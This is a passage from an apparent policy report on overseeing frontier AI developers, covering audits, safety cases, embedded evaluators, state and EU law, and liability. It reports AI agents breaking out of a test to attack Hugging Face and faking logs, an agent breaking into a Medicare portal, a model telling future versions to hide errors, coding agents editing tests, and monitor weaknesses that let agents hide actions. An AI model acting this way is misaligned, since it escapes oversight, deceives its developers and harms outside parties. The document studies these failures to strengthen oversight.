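Anthropic's revision is a good example of how competition weakens self-imposed limits. A company that pauses loses time and money and gives its rivals an advantage. If the rivals carry on, dangerous models may arrive just as soon, from a company that cares less about safety. Each developer therefore has a defensible reason not to pause alone, and because it wrote its own rules, it can rewrite them when they put it at a disadvantage. A pledge that depends on having a significant lead makes this worse in a close race, because at most one company can be well ahead of all the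 others, and when the leaders are level, the pledge requires none of them to pause.

Competition does not always stop developers from pausing. OpenAI held back its largest training run while Anthropic and Google were competing with it, and a month later it gave up a planned release.

The timing of the pauses limits how much they prove. When OpenAI's staff had only internal warnings, on 27 June and 5 July, they let the evaluation continue or restarted it within two days. The long pauses began after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and the press was covering it, when continuing carried risks of its own, including lawsuits. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will stop for a few weeks after a public failure. A safety framework has the harder task of making them stop before any harm occurs, on evidence that only they have seen.

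The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that. The evidence came from internal tests, and the model had not reached the public. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, with a new incident and another training pause that same month, so it is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped the release in a quieter year.

The company also makes these decisions internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses models and advises the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI itself chose the tests and safeguards it wanted in place before resuming its largest training run.

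## What an outside audit can establish

In an audit, an independent outside party assesses a developer's systems, practices or claims against a standard. This gives outsiders an alternative to trusting the developer's judgement of its own safety.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds to the definition the condition that the auditor must have deep and secure access to information the company does not publish. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched an organisation called AVERI to promote such audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

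An evaluation measures what a model does, while an audit checks whether a claim is true or whether a company meets a standard. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent edits its own tests in fewer than one task in a thousand. An evaluator would give the agent tasks and count how many involve such edits. An auditor might do the same, but would also check how the developer got its figure, whether it left out any bad runs, and whether it tested the checkpoint that customers now use.

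In an internal audit, a company's own employees do the auditing. They know the business better than outsiders do, but they answer to the management they are auditing. Certification is narrower than an audit because it only confirms that a company or product meets a published standard. For example, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, confirms that a company has certain management processes, but it does not confirm that any of the company's models is safe.

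Much of the outside work that developers commission is not an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes specialists who try a model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. Their responses are useful evidence but do not verify any claim. OpenAI's methodology reviews are closer to an audit. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside reviewers could not easily repeat such large experiments, so they spent several weeks examining the methods. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

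### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, framed the debate about how much access auditors need. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. At the time, most outside testers could do little more than send queries.

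An auditor who can only query the coding agent could estimate how often it edits tests on the auditor's own tasks. The estimate would have the weaknesses of any such evaluation, and the auditor would also have to trust that the model answering the queries is the one the developer means to release.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards bad behaviour, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what it can do, or check its activations for signs that it has detected a test. In a study of audit access, Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

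Some causes of bad behaviour lie outside the model, where no number of queries would uncover them. An auditor who can read the scoring program may find that it gives full marks even when the model has edited the tests. Monitoring records may show that an alarm went off, and the engineer on duty can explain why nobody acted on it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the point to the Hugging Face breach. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, and Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. The danger often depends as much on monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the developer with an employee's access.

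### Trading access for queries and computing power

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it exposes trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) investigated whether an auditor could make up for less access with more of another resource, such as data or compute.

They simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see and returns a verdict. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe had access to, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. For each combination, they trained probes of several designs, tested them on new cases and kept the best score. Then they drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well. If a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many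 queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, and vice versa.

The first task was to measure how unfairly a classifier treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers trained for the purpose. The quantity to estimate was the gap between the average predictions for the two groups:

Δ = | average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0 |

where f(x) is the classifier's prediction for person x. Queries and computing power mattered more here than access. Basic statistics suggests why, since the gap depends only on the outputs. If an auditor simply compares yes-or-no predictions for two equal groups, and about half the predictions are yes, the standard error after n queries is roughly 1/√n. That is 10 percentage points after 100 queries and 1 point after 10,000.

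In the second task, the developer cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access was decisive here, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most. This is probably because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, while the early layers still hold much information about the input.

In the third task, the probe had to detect whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. On kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data, more computing power improved its score, but more access did not always do so.

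These results are good evidence against a single access rule for every audit, but weaker evidence about how much access an auditor needs at OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. The experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, although Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documents and logs. The study therefore doesn't justify a developer offering auditors extra queries instead of its records of ignored alarms.

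### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence, but a reader who sees only their conclusions cannot tell which justifies more. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The proposal describes this as best practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor assumes progressively less, and at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

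Anthropic's 2026 incidents show why auditors should assess the whole company. An auditor could have tested Claude perfectly and still missed that a contractor's supposedly closed exercise was connected to the internet. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from one part examined in isolation. They want auditors to examine computing hardware and management as well as software, and to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

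AAL-4 is so hard because the auditor would have to prove a negative. Checking the logs a company hands over is fairly easy, but it is much harder to establish that the company has no other logs and is not running an undisclosed model on some of its chips.

### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research shows how much auditors can learn under tight restrictions. Goyal and colleagues, who describe it as the only external investigation of the incident, report that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers initially had only two days,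 and OpenAI then invited them back twice.

They had far more to read than they could manage. Even if all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the agents' roughly 70,000 messages and files.

They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

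Human spot checks can reduce this problem but not remove it. If a researcher rereads 300 randomly chosen messages and finds that the AI interpreted them all correctly, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 per cent. That still allows up to about 700 misread messages among 70,000. A few errors would barely change a count, such as the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. They could matter more for conclusions about why the agents attacked, which may rest on a few revealing passages that an AI reader could miss.

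Access to the main model would have helped most with the question of motive. It would have let the investigators test their explanation that the agents wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. They could have told new agents in a sealed environment exactly what the scorer checked, and seen whether those agents still tried to break out.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

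The evaluation clearly helped OpenAI, but it gave outsiders much less information. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently say what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Safety cases

The claim "our model is safe" is too vague to audit. A safety case replaces it with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides its main claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. An auditor can then check whether the evidence is sound and whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the main one.

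Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to explain why their own platform was safe, not just follow a list of rules. This approach is appealing for AI partly because the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules.

OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for the training of its models, and its outside assessors will examine parts of the reasoning. Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own safeguards or those of its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from OpenAI's announcement:

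1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first claim is already open to question. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model had begun leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will have to find out whether anything in training rewarded this behaviour.

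The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion means little if the monitors would have missed it. Suppose an auditor begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that a model has attempted subversion once during internal use, and the monitors report nothing. If they would catch 95 per cent of such attempts, the suspicion should fall to about 1 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 0.012

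If they would catch only half, it should fall to 11 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did, so the fourth claim may be the hardest to support for the newest models.

Even if all four claims held, they would cover only the models and periods that Apollo examined. A safety case for a later checkpoint would need new evidence, or an argument that the old evidence still applies.

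### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

OpenAI announced Apollo's work on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table draws on the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and on what the assessors and the press have said about the terms.

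| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Agreed checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, whether monitors detect such behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR proposed; scope of the second part not settled |
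| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Cannot publish results on models that are only used internally |
| Goodfire | What models' internals reveal during training | Internal models, through its own interpretability tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

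Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. This is the largest outside audit team whose size is public. OpenAI can withhold data if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

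METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, within the chosen training run and the agreed access. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains that METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed.

The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which additional access it requests and whether OpenAI grants it. OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sends and can request redactions from the published report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Infobae reports that Transluce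 also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training and will publish some findings, but they will not verify a claim for outsiders, so their work is not really an audit. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. OpenAI may well learn more from Goodfire than from some of the auditors, but the public should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent check.

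### How this compares with employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The November agreements do not do that. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable to" that of an employee.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that the four assessors have very narrow access. Only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

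The events before the Hugging Face breach suggest that these restrictions matter, because some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board while the leaders handling a related failure did not. An auditor trying to learn why the information didn't reach those leaders would want to read the staff's messages from those days and interview whoever was on call. A manager who picks the interviewees could leave that person out without meaning to hide anything.

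In October, METR proposed a way for outsiders to investigate the worst behaviour that a developer's agents might plausibly show. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's actual assessment would be less extensive than the one it had proposed.

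OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which it accepted independent assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the company may have kept its promise under the accord but worries that it is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

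The critics are right about the pledge, but the agreements are better than what OpenAI offered before. Its 2025 terms required assessors to submit their publications for approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo can now publish an unfavourable conclusion and tell readers what is missing from the evidence. Transluce still cannot publish results about internal models, which outsiders know least about.

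Anthropic has also given outsiders access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside the company, imagining he was a malicious Claude trying to start a "rogue deployment" without getting caught. But in its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR had more access than freedom to publish. A company that gives auditors plenty of access but controls what they publish can learn a lot from an audit without telling the public much.

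### Dependence on the company

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which has long been a problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

AI auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Only a few developers build frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in examining them could lose its work if it gets a reputation for causing trouble. That risk can influence what an auditor chooses to investigate, even if no one threatens it.

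Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people moving between auditors and developers wait before starting work. They also propose standard contracts, to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want to explore ways of paying auditors that do not make them dependent on the companies they audit.

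These safeguards would help, but standard contracts matter most because auditors' dependence on developers for access is the harder problem. A developer that negotiates separately with each auditor can offer better terms to those it likes. Publishing the requests that developers refuse, as Transluce plans to do, would partly remedy this, and any auditor could easily start now.

### Secrets on both sides

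CNA reports that companies worry embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor. Auditors could also become targets for spies, because they would see weights, code and unpatched weaknesses at several developers.

To protect sensitive material during the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may read. But an AI system can miss important details, as AI readers did in the Hugging Face investigation.

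Even letting people query a model carries some risk, because they can use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A decision about deeper access should therefore weigh the added risk against what the auditor could learn. Banks and drug companies let outsiders examine valuable secrets under contract, and there is no good reason to think AI companies could not do the same.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score will mean less. MINT Research describes methods that keep the questions hidden. In one, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secure computation goes further by letting two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. In one confidential biosecurity test, the computation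 took just over a minute. These methods protect test questions well, but they don't help with interviewing engineers.

Some delay in publishing findings is also reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors reveal them. Security researchers commonly allow this, because a published weakness helps attackers until someone fixes it. A fixed deadline would stop the company from using the delay to hide a finding indefinitely.

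### Missing standards and false reassurance

An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but an AI auditor often has only the developer's own safety framework to check against, and the developer can rewrite it.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses part of the problem by setting out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues cite another proposal, for "audit cards" that record what access an auditor had. Both would make audits easier to compare, but neither defines how much subversion, or how many missed alarms, would make a system too dangerous to use. Until developers and governments agree on that, an auditor can confirm that a company keeps its rules but can't determine whether the rules are good enough.

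An audit could make matters worse if people trust it more than it deserves. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which an outside adviser had helped check. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

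A milder case has already occurred in AI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final version. A customer who heard only that the institute had tested GPT-5.5 would have thought the safeguards were more thoroughly verified than they were.

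Brundage and colleagues argue that audit reports should state their level of assurance and the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that a conclusion should lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Many conclusions would soon lapse at developers that release a new model every couple of months, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated checks on whatever changes quickly, with deeper reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

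Imperfect audits can give false reassurance, but without them the public would have only the developer's word. They should therefore be labeled honestly rather than abandoned. If Transluce finds a serious problem, it can report it to the board's committee and, subject to redactions, to the public, but the terms it has published give it no power to delay a release.

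## What regulators can find out and what they can order

An auditor who finds a serious problem has to persuade someone else to act on it. A regulator may be able to order the developer to act, but only if a law gives it that power and it hears about the problem in time.

Information powers let officials demand documents, receive incident reports, question staff or test a model themselves. Intervention powers let them order a fix, withdraw a model or suspend its development. If a coding agent has been editing its own tests, officials would probably need information powers to learn of the edits, and they would need intervention powers to have the agent withdrawn. Fines are a weak form of intervention, because they come after the violation and a rich company may prefer to pay than comply.

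| Instrument | What officials can find out | What they can order | Does it cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Documents on request, incident reports, results of their own tests | Fixes, risk reduction, withdrawal from the EU market; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly |
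| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | No direct orders; penalties up to $1 million per violation through the courts | Yes, through summaries and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Much the same, plus mandatory independent audits | Penalties | Yes, as in California |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California, plus who owns the developer | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, as in California |
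| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Verifiers' methods and funding | Loss of a verifier's official status | Only if a developer volunteers |
| California AB 1405 (registry by January 2029) | Who the auditors are, and complaints about them | Removal of an auditor from the registry | Only if an audit covers it |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | What companies choose to share | Nothing | Only if companies include it |

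The European Commission has the widest powers both to investigate developers and to order them to act. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, which can include access to source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Refusing a request carries the same maximum fine as breaking the rules. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

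The three American state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The template does not let officials halt a training run or withdraw a model. Illinois was the first state to add compulsory independent audits, and developers there must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York legislators dropped audits from the final RAISE Act.

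*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53's approach of putting information first as a way to avoid regulating too early or too late. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and uses that evidence to write better laws later. This is sensible if the risks grow slowly enough for a second round of legislation, but it offers little help to an official who receives an alarming report and has no power to act on it.

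SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the people who check AI systems. Under SB 813, California will designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and must publish its criteria by January 2028. No developer has to hire one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling audits of compliance with state law.

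The White House Accord has even less legal force, because nobody can enforce it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded assessors, according to ITPro. A public promise can also gain legal force indirectly, because a company that breaks one may be deceiving its customers, which consumer law forbids.

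### Which duties begin before release

The Commission should learn early about a model meant for the European market. The developer must notify it within two weeks of crossing the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, though the full model report is due only at release. It is less clear how the Act applies to models that never reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only writes research code, and the Commission could reply that the code produces the next product. The Commission's strongest order, withdrawal from the market, has no obvious use against a model that was never on the market.

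In the American states, the detailed public report is also due at release, but several duties start earlier. One is to send quarterly summaries of internal risk, although New York can agree to another reasonable schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires every incident report to state whether internal use was involved. Illinois developers send their summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

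These duties give the states some information about internal deployment, but only what the developer reports. The Commission can test a model, but the template gives no such right to a state official who doubts a developer's summary.

### What Washington can order

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but the federal government has already used powers meant for other purposes to restrict models. The Department of Commerce used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Export controls can keep foreigners from using a model, but they were poorly suited to the incident at Hugging Face, where an American company's agents attacked another company during a test.

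The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would give the US government a more suitable power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary would license independent organisations to assess developers, and that companies could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying.

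The word "imminent" severely limits this power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a discussion draft from June defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a cyberattack. If that definition applied, the secretary could hardly have used the power on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders looked at an alert and decided to let the run continue. Even the non-profit Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants officials to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier.

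A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day. The requirement would address developers' ability to stop their systems, but OpenAI's other problems in July were more serious.

The future of the FRONTIER Act is unclear. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill as introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also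 add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto it.

### Why laws count computing power

Legislators want to regulate dangerous models, but nobody can measure danger directly. A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the results of a behavioural test may not carry over to real use. Neither test is possible until the developer has trained the model, but some of the duties should apply before then.

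Most of these laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A developer can estimate it in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training a model with 200 billion such weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This model would face the EU's stricter duties, because the EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The three states' laws start at 10^26 operations, so they would not cover it.

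Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger and can miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10^25, well below the states' threshold. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it runs, and AISI's hacking tests show how much an agent can gain from more of it.

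A compute threshold also covers models that are no longer especially dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is still above the European threshold, although far more capable models now exist.

The states add a second proxy, annual revenue above $500 million, to decide which developers count as "large" and have the heavier duties. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But a well-funded company that trained a frontier model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would not have to submit the quarterly summaries, which are meant to reveal internal use.

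EU law allows for both kinds of error in the compute threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. This is a good use of a proxy, since officials can use compute to decide where to look first and then apply their own judgement. But to make that judgement, they still need a way to measure how dangerous a model is.

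This problem also weakens rules that companies write for themselves, as a dispute over SB 53 shows. The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and that proxy tests and its own experts had found no such capability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. To enforce the framework, a regulator would first have to show that the model had a capability that nobody knows how to test properly.

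### The Medicare portal under each law

OpenAI learned on 11 August that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal in June, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Some of the laws were not yet in force, but what follows assumes that all of them were.

| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline, counting from 11 August | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguable | 16 August, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office |
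| California SB 53 | Probably not | 26 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | 14 August | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | 14 August | Department of Financial Services |
| SB 813, AB 1405 and the White House Accord | No | None | Nobody |

Under the state laws, the answer is probably not, because they define a critical safety incident largely by the harm it causes, and the Medicare break-in hurt nobody. The list in Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" and continues with harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. SB 53 uses nearly the same list.

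The last item on California's list does not require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Medicare agent would probably not qualify, because it got past Australia's blocks rather than OpenAI's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to qualifying because they faked records of their own actions, though apparently not to fool human reviewers.

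The answer in the EU is less certain. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and breaking into a government site might count as one. But the Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and this incident happened outside the EU.

Most of the delay would have remained even under a strict law. Every deadline starts when the developer finds out, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Under the shortest deadline, OpenAI would have reported 27 days before it emailed Australia, but to an office in Springfield or New York. None of the three state laws requires that office to pass the report on to a foreign government.

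The exercise suggests two simple amendments. Legislators could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, regardless of the damage, and to notify the victim as well as the state. Some of the extra reports would be trivial, and Ziosi's study warns that California has to work out how to sort them, but a few dozen incidents a year from a handful of companies should be manageable.

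### Liability and the second incident

Courts can hold a developer responsible under general law, without a statute on AI. The first obstacle is that an AI agent is not a person. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues, in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for that employee's conduct. No rule yet makes companies liable for their AI agents in the same way, so a victim has to show that the people at the company did something wrong.

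In a civil case, that usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is one that a reasonable person would take if

B < P × L

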